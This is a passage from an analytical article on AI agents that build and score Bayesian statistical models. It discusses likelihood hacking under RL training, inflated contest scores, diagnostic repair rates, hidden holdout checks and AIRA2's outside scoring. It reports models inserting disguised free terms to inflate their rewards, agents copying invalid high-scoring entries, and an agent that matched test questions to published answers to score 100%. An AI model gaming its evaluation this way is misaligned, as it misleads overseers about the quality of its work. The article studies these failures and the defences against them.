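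Some bonus terms had names that suggested ordinary statistical practice, such as regularisation, smoothness or a prior on bias. The term labelled regularisation was −10 · log(|p − 0.5| + 0.000001), which adds at least 6.9 nats for any p. Karwowski and colleagues call such names camouflage. The names could mislead a reviewer, but they are not evidence of intent to deceive, because statisticians do use free terms for regularisation and a language model trained on their code would probably reuse the label.

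### How common the exploits were

The evidence that exploits occur is strong, because a program that doesn't inflate its score cannot get a positive reward on binary data if the estimate is accurate. The evidence on how often they occur is much weaker.

The highest failure rates in any single mass test were 12.5% in one run and 20% in the other, but with five to ten programs per test, these could each be a single program. One failure out of eight is compatible with a true rate anywhere from below 1% to about 50%. The totals are more informative:

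| | Run 1 | Run 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Valid programs | 17,522 | 17,042 |
| Programs with a free term | 804 (4.6%) | 606 (3.6%) |
| Programs with a positive reward | 64 (0.4%) | 42 (0.2%) |
| Programs at the reward ceiling | 5 | 12 |

For comparison, the researchers collected 1,400 programs from seven untrained language models, and a heuristic classifier flagged 0.79% of them. This base rate doesn't establish how much training increased the problem, because Qwen3-4B was not one of the seven models and the classifier doesn't measure the same thing as a count of free terms, some of which may be harmless. In a wider set of six training runs without safeguards, the exact mass test flagged 11 of 961 sampled programs, or 1.1%, which is close to the base rate. At least one exploit appeared at step 0, probably before any training.

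In a March 2026 abstract, Karwowski and colleagues wrote that training drove violation rates "well above the untrained-model baseline". The data better support the later abstract, which claims only that the trained models discovered exploits within the first few steps.

Even rare exploits could matter in longer training. If 159 programs have rewards near −2 and one reaches +20, that one is about 22 nats above the average, while the others are 0.14 below it. The exploit has far more influence on the next update than any legitimate improvement. The runs ended after fewer than thirty steps, so they don't show whether exploits would eventually have become dominant.

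### Inflated scores in a public contest

A contest in spring 2026 produced similar errors outside the laboratory. In Parameter Golf, OpenAI invited the public to train small language models within limits of ten minutes of training time and 16 megabytes. OpenAI measured each model's log score on held-out web text in bits per byte, where lower is better. The starting model scored 1.22, and the best verified entry reached about 1.06.

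Some entries had claimed scores between 0.8 and 1.0. According to a participant's account, *Parameter Golf: Six Weeks to Build the Best LLM* (2026), they combined the neural network with an older compression method that predicts one byte at a time. The network predicts tokens, which can be several bytes long, so the entries had to divide each token's probability among its bytes. For a token with n bytes and probability p, they gave each byte a probability of p^(1/n).

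As a hypothetical example, suppose sixteen four-byte tokens are equally likely and each starts with a different byte. Each first byte should have a probability of 1/16, but the formula gives 1/2, so the sixteen probabilities add up to 8 instead of 1. If the network worked alone, the token's score would still be correct, because the four halves multiply back to 1/16. But if the compression method takes over after the first byte and predicts the other three with near certainty, the entry is scored at about one bit for a token that should take four. When the contestants corrected the formula, the combination of network and compression method did worse than the baseline.

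In another group of entries, the code used the token it was supposed to predict to determine whether to raise that token's probability. This is the same kind of error as computing p from the observed coin flips. A later entry removed the faulty parts, and the rest was good enough to stay in the final best model.

These entries had inflated scores on held-out text, so withholding data does not prevent the problem on its own. The role of automated builders is less clear. OpenAI's *What Parameter Golf taught us* (2026) reports that the vast majority of entrants mentioned using coding agents, and that agents sometimes copied invalid entries with unusually strong scores. Neither account states whether a person or an agent first wrote the faulty formula. OpenAI itself reproduced every entry on the main leaderboard and used an automated reviewer to flag suspicious submissions for people to inspect.

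These errors can also affect later research. *Parameter Golf* (Paudel and Sheshappanavar, 2026) analysed 1,430 entries to find which techniques worked. It excluded 48 entries with scores below 0.9 because of suspected test data leaks, but some of these may have had invalid probabilities instead. It kept entries between 0.9 and 1.0. Among the strongest entries, only combining the network with counts of short sequences clearly helped, and some of that apparent benefit could come from faulty probabilities.

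### A language that keeps the total mass at 1

To prevent likelihood hacking, Karwowski and colleagues designed a small probabilistic language with three rules:

1. The program must use each data point exactly once, by scoring it against a distribution. Later lines may then use its value freely.
2. The program cannot add free terms to the score.
3. Every distribution must have total probability 1. The program may mix distributions with weights that add up to 1, but it may not add their densities.

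The first rule still allows time series, because a program can score Monday's count and then use it to predict Tuesday's. It forbids using Tuesday's count to set the distribution that scores Tuesday's count. A program may also choose between two models at random, as long as both use the same data.

Karwowski and colleagues prove that every program in this language has M = 1, whatever its fixed inputs are. With two observations, for example, the rules ensure that the reported likelihood is a product q(y₁) · q(y₂ | y₁) of two proper distributions. For any fixed y₁, the second factor adds up to 1 over all values of y₂, which leaves q(y₁), and that adds up to 1 over all values of y₁. The full proof shows, for each construct in the language, that combining proper parts gives a proper whole.

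When M = 1, the log M term in the average score is zero, so the program with the highest expected score is the one with the smallest KL divergence from the true process, as the usual argument for the log score assumes. Because M depends only on the program, this guarantee holds however hard a builder searches for high scores. The rules are sufficient but not necessary, so they exclude some proper programs, such as one with a correct custom density written by hand.

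### Checkers for PyMC and Stan

The proof applies to an idealised language. For practical use, the researchers built two checkers that approximate its rules.

SafePyMC inspects a model before fitting and rejects free terms, custom densities and observations that don't come from the supplied data. In a small test, it rejected all 20 exploits and accepted one honest program. The test is weak because the researchers hand-picked the exploits from the programs with the highest rewards, and a ban on free terms was enough to catch them all. Accepting one honest program is also little evidence about false alarms. In a larger collection of 37,339 valid programs, SafePyMC rejected all 116 with a positive reward.

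SafePyMC's rules, as described, would accept the program that computes p from the observed flips, because it contains no free term and its observations come from the right place. Karwowski and colleagues acknowledge that no such checker can be complete in Python, where a program can alter its own objects while it runs.

SafeStan can be stricter because Stan is a more limited language. SafeStan forbids direct changes to the score and requires each protected variable to appear once in a scoring statement, with a built-in distribution, before the program uses it for anything else. These rules are meant to ensure that every program passing the full check has a total mass of 1.

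The researchers tested a lighter version during 12 steps of training on the coin task. They translated the PyMC programs into Stan and penalised those that failed the check. The system penalised eight of the 4,800 programs, five of them because a comment mentioned PyMC's command for free terms. A program also keeps its reward if the translation fails. No translation failed in this run, but a builder under enough pressure could learn to write programs that the translator can't handle.

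In a separate run, the language model GPT-5.2 judged 9,203 programs and classified five as likelihood hacking. Three received a penalty. The other two kept their rewards because the judge's confidence was below 0.8.

Across three training runs with one of these safeguards, the exact mass test found no violations in 638 sampled programs, compared with 11 in 961 without safeguards. At the same 1.1% rate, 638 programs would have contained about seven violations on average. The difference is encouraging, but programs from the same run are not independent, and there were only nine runs in total.

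The restrictions also exclude many models that people write. The researchers used a language model to try to translate 1,163 public Stan models into SafeStan, then ran the translations to confirm that the results matched.

| Result | Models | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Already compatible | 315 | 27% |
| Compatible after a mechanical change | 406 | 35% |
| Needs a larger change | 442 | 38% |

This gives a compatibility rate of 62%. The researchers project that it would rise to 79.5% if SafeStan had a built-in mixture command and authors replaced flat priors with wide proper ones. Adding the mixture command is only an engineering task. Replacing flat priors requires choosing a width, which affects the score. Doubling the width of an already very wide prior lowers log Z by about 0.69 per parameter. Many of the remaining models use likelihoods that SafeStan lacks, including those for censored data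 and hidden states.

### What a proper program can still get wrong

A proper program, meaning one with a total mass of 1, can still be a very poor model. The clinic's Poisson model is proper, and so is a model that gives dugong lengths a standard deviation of a kilometre. Being proper only makes a program's score comparable with the scores of other proper programs.

A proper program can also memorise the data. If a language model is given three heads and writes a program in which heads are certain, that program has a total mass of 1 and a log-likelihood of 0, the best possible score for a proper program. Its score on any new dataset that includes a tail is minus infinity. A builder needs held-out data to catch memorisation and the safe language to catch an inflated mass, because neither catches both.

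The theorem also concerns the exact value of Z, which a real evaluator usually has to estimate. We can infer a risk from this, because a program whose posterior is hard to explore may receive an estimate that is too high, and selecting for high scores will favour such errors. In the coin experiment's final audit, the researchers examined 108 programs with positive rewards and found evidence of a faulty mass in 86, but could not settle the other 22 numerically. Their guarantee does not cover numerical overflow, and they warn that models whose likelihood has no exact formula would give an optimiser new ways to exploit the inference algorithm.

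### AutoStan's score

AutoStan also relies on the program it is scoring to compute the log probabilities used in the score. The agent's Stan program must output a vector called `log_lik`, with one log probability per test observation, and the evaluation script computes the NLPD from it. The agent cannot read the test data, but the script passes the test responses to the agent's program, which needs them to compute the vector.

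A program could therefore set every entry of `log_lik` to 100 and receive an NLPD of −100. It could also include the test responses in the fit. Dürr writes that the NLPD "cannot be gamed by over- or under-confident predictions". This is correct on average for proper distributions, but the script does not check that `log_lik` comes from such a distribution.

Dürr reports no exploitation, and the scores show no sign of it. On the synthetic datasets, no model scored more than trivially better than the true process, though an inflated vector could have beaten it by any amount. AutoStan also never trains the agent's language model on the scores. Still, the six runs evaluated only 63 programs. At the 0.79% base rate found in other language models, a sample of that size would contain no exploit about 60% of the time.

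The evaluator could test directly for a faulty probability mass. In their regression experiment, Karwowski and colleagues replaced a test response with many different values and added up the densities the program reported. AutoStan's script could do the same, since it already controls the responses the program receives. For a proper model the total would be 1, apart from numerical error, so a vector filled with a constant would fail immediately.

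## How often diagnostic feedback repairs the model

Revising a model in response to diagnostics often improves it. The strongest evidence comes from *Calibration, Not Compilation*, in which Jian Xu and colleagues measured how often a set of diagnostics detects a wrong program and how often language models fix the program after reading the results.

### The combined verdict

Xu and colleagues accept a program only if it meets all of these conditions:

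- It runs.
- Every R-hat is below 1.05.
- The sampler reports at most 15 divergences.
- No posterior predictive p-value is within 0.01 of 0 or 1.
- Its average log score on held-out data is no more than 0.15 below that of a correct reference program.

The researchers could apply the last condition because they simulated the data and knew the right model. The condition is fairly lenient. Suppose a regression with normal noise omits a predictor that explains a quarter of the variance the other predictors leave unexplained. The omission lowers the average log score by −½ · log(1 − 0.25), or 0.14, so the program would typically pass. It would typically pass the four predictive checks too, because it estimates the overall mean and spread from the data.

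### Detecting planted errors

The benchmark contains 20 pairs of programs, with one correct and one faulty program in each pair, and ten simulated datasets per pair. All the faulty programs run. Their faults include a normal distribution for data with outliers, a Poisson distribution for counts that vary too much for it, and a missing predictor. The table brings together the study's results for single diagnostics and for combinations of diagnostics.

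| Checks | Faulty programs flagged | Correct programs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Unit tests | 0% | 0% |
| Simulation-based calibration | 5% | 5% |
| Convergence diagnostics | 6% | 2% |
| Posterior predictive checks | 56% | 0% |
| Log score against the correct program | 59% | 0% |
| Predictive checks, convergence diagnostics and simulation-based calibration | 62% | 2% |
| Those three, plus log score against a simple regression | 68% | 2% |
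| Those three, plus log score against the best of several standard models | 78% | 2% |
| Full verdict, with the correct program | 88% | 2% |

The unit tests here check only that a program runs and returns finite numbers in the right format. Every program in the benchmark does this, so the 0% result follows from the design and is not a finding about software testing.

Simulation-based calibration, which does not use the real data, flagged the same share of correct programs as faulty ones, so it did no better than chance. Adding it to the predictive checks and convergence diagnostics left detection at 62%.

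A real user has no correct program to compare with, so the relevant repair rates are 62% to 78%. The 78% rate depends on the library of standard models including a model close to the correct one. That is likely for the textbook errors in this benchmark, but less likely for an unusual dataset.

The full verdict detected nearly every instance of most error types, but only 80% of programs that ignored differences between groups, 56% of those that ignored changes in volatility, and 26% of those with a faulty link function.

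Xu and colleagues also tested whether the pattern of failed checks reveals the type of error. A simple rule identified the right type out of seven in 61% of detected cases and ranked it in the top two in 77%. Most of the rule's mistakes involved three errors that all make the predictions too narrow: ignoring excess variation, restricting a parameter to too small a range, and using a prior that conflicts with the data. A builder can therefore receive an accurate description of the misfit and still choose the wrong repair.

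### Repairing planted errors

In the repair experiments, fifteen language models tried to fix eight of the faulty programs. Four of the programs had errors visible in the code, such as a noise level fixed at a tiny value, and nearly every model fixed these whatever kind of feedback it received. The other four were standard code that was wrong for the data, and success in fixing them varied with the kind of feedback.

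In one condition, the prompt only said that the model might be misspecified and asked for a correction. In another, it reported that the unit tests had passed. In the third, it gave the diagnostics and described the misfit in plain language, but did not name the distribution that would fix it. Each attempt allowed up to three revisions.

Across 228 matched attempts, the models fixed 46% of the programs when given diagnostics, 36% without feedback and 27% when given the unit-test report. In 42 cases only the attempt with diagnostics succeeded, and in 19 only the attempt without feedback did. This difference is statistically significant, but all the attempts involve the same four errors, so it may not extend to other errors.

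The benefit varied greatly between language models. GPT-5.1's repair rate rose from 33% without feedback to 92% with diagnostics, and Claude Sonnet 4.6's rose from 75% to 100%. The weakest language models fixed almost nothing in any condition. GPT-5.5's rate was 83% with and without diagnostics, and DeepSeek-V4-flash's was lower with them, at 67% compared with 83%. Most of these percentages are based on only twelve attempts each.

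Replacing the raw numbers in the feedback with a plain description of the misfit raised Qwen2.5-Coder-32B's repair rate from 33% to 50%. The 7B version's rate stayed at zero, apparently because it couldn't identify which distribution to use instead.

### Repairing programs written from scratch

Planted errors may differ from the ones language models make, so Xu and colleagues also asked nine models to write programs from neutral descriptions of nine kinds of task. Depending on the model, 74% to 100% of the programs ran. Of those that ran, between 15% (Claude Sonnet 4.6) and 47% (GPT-4o-mini) were misspecified. This test used simulated data.

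The models then tried to repair the misspecified programs under six kinds of feedback. The published totals cover 98 programs by seven of the more capable models, but the study's results for individual models imply at most about 90 misspecified programs across all nine models. The last column below therefore adds up the individual results for every model except GPT-4o-mini, covering about 66 programs.

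| Feedback | Repaired, published total | Repaired, sum of individual results |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnostics | 84% | 86% |
| Review by another language model | 71% | 67% |
| General checklist for Bayesian modelling | 63% | 59% |
| None | 46% | 52% |
| Summary of the data, plus report that unit tests passed | 46% | 39% |
| Report that unit tests passed | 36% | 17% |

Diagnostics rank first in both columns, so the discrepancy doesn't change the main result. The comparison with the reviewing model is the least certain. Its p-value of 0.029 would not remain significant after a correction for the study's five comparisons, while the other four would. The reviewing model was a strong baseline because it read the program and a summary of the data.

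Diagnostics did not help every language model. Gemini-3.1-pro repaired all of its programs without feedback but only 71% with diagnostics, and GPT-4o-mini's repair rate fell from 41% to 18%. The samples are small, but they show that a correct diagnosis does not guarantee a better revision.

### Why a passing test can suppress repair

A unit test that passes every program that runs cannot show whether the statistical model is right. Yet Claude Sonnet 4.6 fixed 75% of the planted errors without feedback and only 25% after a report that all tests had passed. On its own programs, its success rate fell from 50% to zero. Xu and colleagues attribute this to false confidence, in which the language model treats the pass as evidence that the program is fine and does not look for the real fault.

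That explanation is plausible, but the experiment did not test it separately. In the condition without feedback, the model also received a warning that its program might be misspecified. In the unit-test condition, it received a reassuring result instead, so the missing warning could account for some of the difference. The effect also reversed for two Gemini 2.5 models, which fixed more planted errors after the unit-test report than without feedback.

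Evidence from ordinary programming helps separate the two explanations. Bansal, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *VIBEPASS*, gave language models faulty solutions to programming problems and told them that the code contained a bug. The average repair rate was 47.6% without a test, 45.9% with a test supplied from an earlier task, and 41.6% when the model first wrote its own test. Only a little over half of the tests exposed the bug. In cases where both the supplied test and the model's own test were valid and exposed the bug, the repair rate was 64.2% with the model's own test and 63.9% without a test. The overall loss therefore seems to come mainly from tests that missed the bug or expected the wrong output, which can mislead a model even when it has been told that a bug exists.

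In *Revisit Self-Debugging with Self-Generated Tests for Code Generation*, Chen, Tao and colleagues (2025) found that two rounds of debugging with feedback from reliable tests raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score from 77% to 86% on one set of basic Python problems. The same kind of debugging worked poorly on basic problems when the models wrote their own tests, because those tests often rejected correct programs or accepted wrong ones.

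Statistical checks could cause the same harm, although none of these studies tested that. An uninformative pass, such as one on a mean the model has just fitted, may discourage a deeper revision when the builder's feedback lists it beside a real failure. The risk is greatest when every listed check passes but the model still has a fault that none of them detects, as with the clinic's negative binomial model.

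### How far this answers the Goodhart worry

In the experiment on programs written from scratch, Xu and colleagues counted a program as repaired if its held-out log score was close enough to that of the correct program. They did not rely on the program's own diagnostics, so the 84% is good evidence that the models fixed real faults rather than just making the warnings disappear. Kanda and colleagues, by contrast, evaluated RefineStat mainly with the same diagnostics that decide which programs it keeps.

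But the published algorithm also uses the correct program, called the reference, to decide when to stop. After each revision it computes the full verdict, including the comparison with the reference, and returns the program only if the verdict is positive or all three revisions have been used. This prevents a program far worse than the reference from ending the loop early, however good its other diagnostics look, but real users have no reference and can't make this check.

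The study does not report how often a revised program passed the checks that need no reference but was still wrong, which is the number needed to measure a Goodhart effect here. A rough calculation gives the rate before any revision. Of GPT-5.1's runnable programs, 34% were misspecified. If the checks catch 62% of these and wrongly reject 2% of the correct ones, about 17% of the accepted programs are wrong. If they catch 78%, about 10% are wrong. This assumes that the checks detect GPT-5.1's own errors as often as they detect planted ones.

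Revision could raise or lower the figure. It corrects some rejected programs, but it can also make a detectable error undetectable, for instance by matching only the statistic named in the feedback.

The limit of three revisions also kept the optimisation mild. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) studied longer searches in ordinary programming, where agents could see tests of individual features but not the tests that combined them. The agents passed nearly all the visible tests, yet Claude Code's pass rate on the hidden tests was 43 to 48 percentage points lower. Further search did not close the gap, and in several settings the worst cases got worse. The tasks ranged from a data parser to an operating system kernel, and the gap tended to be smaller for smaller programs, so the figures don't transfer directly to a short statistical model. Even so, they make it unsafe to assume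 that later revisions would be as useful as the first three.

Xu and colleagues also did not train any model on the verdict. When Karwowski and colleagues trained models on a likelihood score, exploits appeared within the first few steps. Without such training, the instructions may matter more. In *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026) found little overfitting when machine-learning agents had neutral instructions, but reliable overfitting when agents could access the validation data and were told to maximise the validation score by any means.

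The tasks probably made repair easier too. They were small, classical problems, and many of the planted errors had a well-known fix, such as replacing a Poisson distribution with a negative binomial. A language model that recognises the symptom can often recall the fix from its training. With real data, there may be no well-known fix that gives a correct model.

### Which errors survive optimisation

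Xu and colleagues list several ways their approach can fail. Some only waste effort. A weak model may receive the right diagnosis and still be unable to fix the program, and simulation-based calibration requires too many fits to be practical for large models. Other failures let a wrong program pass or make a correct one fail, so they affect which program repeated revision produces. The study documents some of these failures in its benchmark, but the direction in which an optimiser would drift has to be derived.

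If the builder stops as soon as the model passes the checks, the errors most likely to remain are those that no statistic tracks, such as the faulty link function. This can happen even if the builder doesn't exploit the checks, because revision removes only the faults they detect.

Overly wide predictions can also hide errors, which is one reason the verdict missed a fifth of the programs that ignored differences between groups. A builder judged only by predictive checks could come to favour wide predictions, since adding variation is an easy general-purpose edit. The log score penalises this. A normal model whose standard deviation is 50% too large loses 0.13 per observation on average, which is enough to matter to a builder that maximises the score but still within the study's limit of 0.15.

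False alarms push revision towards models that are easy to sample. The main results exclude mixture models and Bayesian neural networks because the sampler could not reliably fit even the correct programs. The 2% false alarm rate is therefore a lower bound for harder models.

For a model meant to explain its data, the greatest danger is a wrong causal structure, because a better log score can actively favour it. Suppose a treatment x has no effect on recovery y, and both influence a satisfaction score z:

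z = x + y + noise

If x, y and the noise are independent with variance 1, a model that predicts y from the treatment x alone correctly finds no effect. A model that also uses z predicts y as (z − x)/2, which gives the treatment an effect of −0.5. This model halves the unexplained variance and raises the average log score by ½ · log 2, or about 0.35. Over 200 patients the total gain is about 69, so cross-validation would almost always select the misleading model. It would also pass the full verdict, because it predicts better than a correct program without z.

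Scholz and Bürkner (2022), in *Prediction can be safely used as a proxy for explanation*, fitted about 1.7 million models to 28,800 simulated datasets and compared models that used the same predictors but different distributions or link functions. For outcomes with only a lower bound, when the predictors were suitable for estimating the treatment effect, a better log score went with a smaller error in that effect in 95% to 99% of datasets. The share fell to between 59% and 79% when the models omitted a common cause of treatment and outcome or included a variable affected by both. With these unsuitable predictors, better-scoring models were also more likely to report an effect that did not exist, unless the rate of such false findings was already close to 100%. The contrast in the size of the errors was weaker for outcomes bounded on both sides.

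The log score is therefore a reasonable guide to a treatment effect once someone has decided which variables belong in the model. It can mislead when the builder is free to add any column that improves the score.

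## Checks the model builder never sees

The clinic's builder stopped revising once its four checks passed, but none of those checks could show that the model ignored the order of the days. A withheld check is a dataset or test statistic used to decide whether to accept a model, with a result the builder never receives during revision. Withholding data catches different faults than withholding a statistic does.

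### Hidden data and hidden statistics

Hidden data reveal when a model has overfit its training data. For example, the regression with 50 observations and 100 coefficients passed a check on its training data but failed the same check on new data. A different statistic computed on the training data would probably not have revealed the problem, because a model that nearly copies its data reproduces most of their features.

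Hidden statistics reveal misfits that have not been reported to the builder. The clinic's negative binomial model would probably also pass its four checks on next month's data, since further outbreaks would produce similar counts. Computing the lag-1 autocorrelation on the existing data reveals the fault.

The clinic could also hide both. Suppose it had kept back the last ten of its thirty days. Their autocorrelation is 0.64, while ten independent days would give about −0.1, with a standard deviation of about 0.27, so even this small hidden sample would be strong evidence against the model. The model would still pass a hidden check on the mean, because the last ten days average 3.0, like the rest.

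The choice of statistic also determines whether a check on hidden data can detect predictions that are too wide. *Calibrated Model Criticism Using Split Predictive Checks* analyzes a normal model with a free mean and a fixed noise level, checked on the mean of new data at the 5% level. If the assumed standard deviation is half the true value, the paper's formula gives a rejection rate of 33% in large samples. If it is twice the true value, the rate falls to about one in 11,000, and more data do not raise it, because the new mean nearly always lands well inside such wide predictions. A hidden check on the standard deviation would reject both models, given enough data.

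The same paper proposes a version of the check that catches overly wide predictions even when the statistic is the mean. It divides the data into many small datasets, runs the check on each, and tests whether the p-values are spread evenly between 0 and 1. If the predictions are too wide, the p-values cluster around one half. This version needs a lot of data, since the recommended settings split 5,000 observations into about 65 datasets of 77 each.

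### The holdout predictive check

Moran and colleagues turned the idea of checking against hidden data into a general procedure, which *Calibrated Model Criticism* developed independently:

1. Split the data into two parts, y_obs and y_new.
2. Fit the model to y_obs only.
3. Draw parameter values from the posterior and simulate a dataset of the same size as y_new. Repeat this many times.
4. Compute the test statistic T for y_new and for every simulated dataset.
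5. Report the share of simulated datasets whose statistic is at least as large as that of y_new.

In the earlier notation, the p-value is

p = Pr( T(y_rep) ≥ T(y_new) | y_obs, y_new )

The ordinary check has the same formula with y_obs in place of y_new. The earlier normal model, with unknown mean μ and known standard deviation σ, shows why the replacement matters. Suppose each part contains n observations and the statistic is the sample mean.

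As before, the simulated mean is normal, centred on the mean of y_obs, with variance 2σ²/n, half of it from uncertainty about μ. If the model is correct, the difference between the means of y_new and y_obs is also normal with variance 2σ²/n, half from noise in the new data and half from noise in the old. The mean of y_new is therefore equally likely to land at any percentile of the predictions, so the p-value is uniform, which is what calibration means. The ordinary check instead compares the predictions with the mean of y_obs, which is always at their centre.

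Moran and colleagues prove that, under standard conditions, this holds in large samples for any statistic that is approximately normal. Their simulations suggest that it roughly holds for some other statistics too.

The calculation must include the uncertainty about μ. If a builder simulated only from its single best estimate, it would predict a variance of σ²/n, half the true value, and a correct model would fail a 5% test 17% of the time. Dutta and Moran (2026) generalize this condition in *Aggregated Posterior Predictive Checks for Generative Modeling*. A check that treats the fitted parameters as known needs far more training data than new data, while one that accounts for uncertainty in them can use similar amounts of each.

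Suppose the readings from the broken instrument in the earlier example follow a Cauchy distribution, whose tails are so heavy that averaging does not reduce the noise. The model predicts that the two parts of the data will have nearly equal means, but the actual means often differ widely. With 100 readings in each part, and a scale of 1 for both the model and the instrument, the holdout check rejects the model 91% of the time, while the ordinary check still returns one half.

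Moran and colleagues also found this contrast in real text. They fitted topic models to 100,000 *New York Times* articles. A topic model treats each article as a mixture of topics, and each topic as a set of word probabilities. For 1,000 further articles, the holdout check used half of each article's words to estimate its topic mixture and the other half to test the model's predictions. They raised the number of topics to 1,000, far more than the data could support. The ordinary p-value stayed near 0.5 throughout, but the holdout check began to reject the model beyond 200 topics.

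The holdout check did not reject models with very few topics. Moran and colleagues connect this to an earlier finding that a model with too few components makes wide predictions to cover the data, which makes the misfit hard to see. So the check's weakness with wide predictions also appears outside the normal model.

In a constructed test, they fitted a linear model to data in which hidden factors had partly nonlinear effects. The ordinary check rejected this wrong model in 12.6% of trials, and the holdout check rejected it in 63.2%. The holdout p-values were not perfectly uniform for a correct model in this setting, so the comparison is somewhat rough, but the gap is large.

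Whether a model passes also depends on how the checker simulates the data. Dutta and Moran fitted a model whose hidden factors follow a normal distribution to data whose factors formed two clusters. When they simulated from the assumed normal distribution, the model almost always failed a holdout check on the overall mean. They then estimated the factors' distribution from a separate part of the data and simulated from that estimate. The p-values were close to uniform, although the model's assumption about the factors was still wrong.

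Their check is meant to work this way, because it tests whether the two-step procedure generates realistic data. But a builder allowed to write the simulation code could turn a failure into a pass without correcting the assumption, so whoever sets the hidden check should also write that code.

### What splitting costs

Tesso and Vehtari object that the holdout check fits the model to much less data, which may make misspecification harder to detect. Moran and colleagues acknowledge the problem. It is easiest to quantify when fitting does not influence the statistic, so the ordinary check is already calibrated. Suppose such a statistic lies, on average, three standard errors from the model's prediction when all the data are used. A two-sided test at the 5% level then detects the misfit 85% of the time. With half the data, the distance shrinks to 2.1 standard errors and the detection rate falls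 to 56%.

Splitting the data is worthwhile despite this drawback when fitting to all of it would have hidden the misfit. For small datasets, *Calibrated Model Criticism* recommends fitting the model to between 50% and 70% of the observations. Holding out very few observations doesn't solve the problem, because they give a poor estimate of the statistic. In the paper's simulations with 1,000 observations, the check was weakest when the model was fitted to 90% of them.

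Tesso and Vehtari prefer a leave-one-out check. For each observation, they fit the model to all the others and compute the predicted probability of a value at or below the one observed. If the model is correct, these probabilities should spread evenly between 0 and 1.

The predictions share nearly all their data, so the probabilities are not independent. In simulations with a correct model, a standard test that assumes independence rejected the model at most 0.2% of the time instead of the intended 5%. One of Tesso and Vehtari's new tests rejected it 4.7% to 5.2% of the time and was much better than the alternatives at detecting heavy-tailed data. The study compares methods that use nearly all the data for fitting, so it does not measure how much power a holdout check would have lost.

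The new tests also miss some errors. Their detection rate fell to zero when the data had lighter tails than the model. AutoStan's agent made such an error when it kept Student-t noise for data with normal noise, so a leave-one-out check of this kind might well have missed it.

Leave-one-out checking also hides no data from the builder. It keeps each observation out of one fit, but a builder that has read the whole dataset, or revised its model after seeing earlier leave-one-out results, has used every observation. Leave-one-out is good for checking a model during revision, especially when there is little data, but it cannot replace a check that the builder never sees.

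### How a hidden check gets used up

A hidden check works only as long as its results have no influence on the model. Suppose a wrong model has a 20% chance of passing. The builder learns that its model has failed and tries another wrong one. If the tries are independent, the chance that at least one of k models passes is

1 − (1 − 0.2)^k

| Number of tries, k | 1 | 3 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
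| Chance that a wrong model passes | 20% | 49% | 67% | 89% | 99% |

If the builder has ten tries, a check that stops four out of five wrong models will let at least one through 89% of the time. For that chance to be only 20%, each wrong model could have no more than a 2.2% chance of passing.

These figures are calculated, not measured on a running system, and they assume that tries are independent, which real tries are not. Ten similar models tested on the same hidden data will mostly pass or fail together, which lowers the figures. A builder that learns from each result can do better than blind retries, which raises them. If it is told that the autocorrelation check failed, it can add a parameter that matches the autocorrelation, and that statistic then provides little evidence about the revised model. Bertran and colleagues make a similar point about prediction scores, noting that after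 many queries to one validation set, reported performance can in principle differ greatly from true performance.

Redrawing the split also gives the builder another chance to pass the check. The holdout p-value depends on which observations are in the hidden part, so a script that splits the data again on every run will eventually produce a favourable split. The person running the builder should split the data only once, before the builder fits its first model.

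### Three sets of data

The same argument implies that the data should be split into three sets. The builder needs feedback to revise its models, so it can use the first set freely. Revision usually produces several finished models, and choosing among them requires a second set, because scores on the first favour whichever model has adapted to it most. Selection inflates the chosen model's score on the second set, so an unbiased evaluation of that model requires a third.

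- The revision set is for fitting, checking and revising, as often as the builder likes.
- The selection set ranks the finished models, and none of its results go back to the builder.
- The verdict set, together with the hidden statistics, tests the one chosen model, once.

If the model fails the final test, its owner can report the failure or collect new data. If the builder uses the result to revise the model again, the final test data becomes a second set of revision data. A program outside the model also has to compute the scores, because a model program that inflates its own likelihood can do so on hidden data too.

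As with cross-validation, the split should match the intended use, for instance by holding out whole groups when the model has to describe new ones. For a model that will forecast far into the future, *Calibrated Model Criticism* suggests hiding the end of the series.

Many datasets are too small to split into three sets. A tenth of the dugong data, for example, is about three animals. In such cases, it seems better to use cross-validation for revision and selection, and to wait for new observations before giving a verdict. The clinic could easily wait, because it gets a new count every day.

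### AIRA2's separate scores

Machine-learning competitions usually supply enough data for a three-way split. *AIRA2* (Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues, 2026) describes a system from Meta that enters such competitions. Its agents write, train and revise predictive models in a similar loop, though the models are mostly neural networks rather than Bayesian programs.

The researchers wanted to close a gap found in an earlier system, which chose its final entry by validation score. Choosing by test score would have raised the share of runs that won a medal by 9 to 13 percentage points. No real competitor could choose that way, but the comparison shows how much the misleading validation scores lowered that share.

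AIRA2 divides the labelled data at random once and reuses the same division in every run. The agents train on 80%. An outside program scores each solution on another 10%, whose labels the agents never see, and returns only the score. The remaining 10% is used only to pick the final entry, which is then scored on the competition's own test set.

The main experiment covered 30 past competitions with three runs each. The table shows the average percentile rank on the human leaderboard, where 100 is first place.

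| | After 24 hours | After 72 hours |
|---|---|---|
| With the protocol | 71.8 | 76.0 |
| Without it | 56.8 | 56.3 |

The differences in the table are 15.0 and 19.7 points, although the paper's text gives them as 13.0 and 18.4. The standard errors are around 4 points, so the benefit is clear. Without the protocol, the agents used their own data splits and reported their own scores, and two more days of search brought no improvement.

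Hambardzumyan and colleagues tested whether the agents had overfitted the search scores. They compared entries picked by those scores with entries picked on the unused 10%, and the results differed only marginally. Performance on the test set also kept improving under both ways of picking. They concluded that the earlier decline came from noisy and faulty scoring, not from memorised data.

In one solution, the code stored the true labels as text but configured the scoring function for numeric labels. The function then returned a perfect loss of 0.0 for any predictions. A search that selected solutions by this score would have kept this one as its best until the end.

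AIRA2 is therefore strong evidence for fixed scoring by an outside program, but weak evidence for a separate selection set. The experiment removed all parts of the protocol at once, and the one part tested separately made little difference. It could matter more with datasets as small as most of those in the AgentBayes comparison, where noisier scores make selection more damaging. The researchers expect that real overfitting may become a problem as agents get more computing power.

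Hidden data must also be impossible to find elsewhere. On a second benchmark, of 20 research tasks, AIRA2 beat the best recorded result on 11. The researchers inspected the code and found problems with five of those successes. In a task on financial questions, the agent had downloaded the original dataset from a public repository, matched the test questions to their published answers and scored 100%. The same could happen with standard statistical examples such as the eight schools data, which are in textbooks, often alongside a good model for them. A language model may have memorized the hidden observations before it starts.

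### Data from changed conditions

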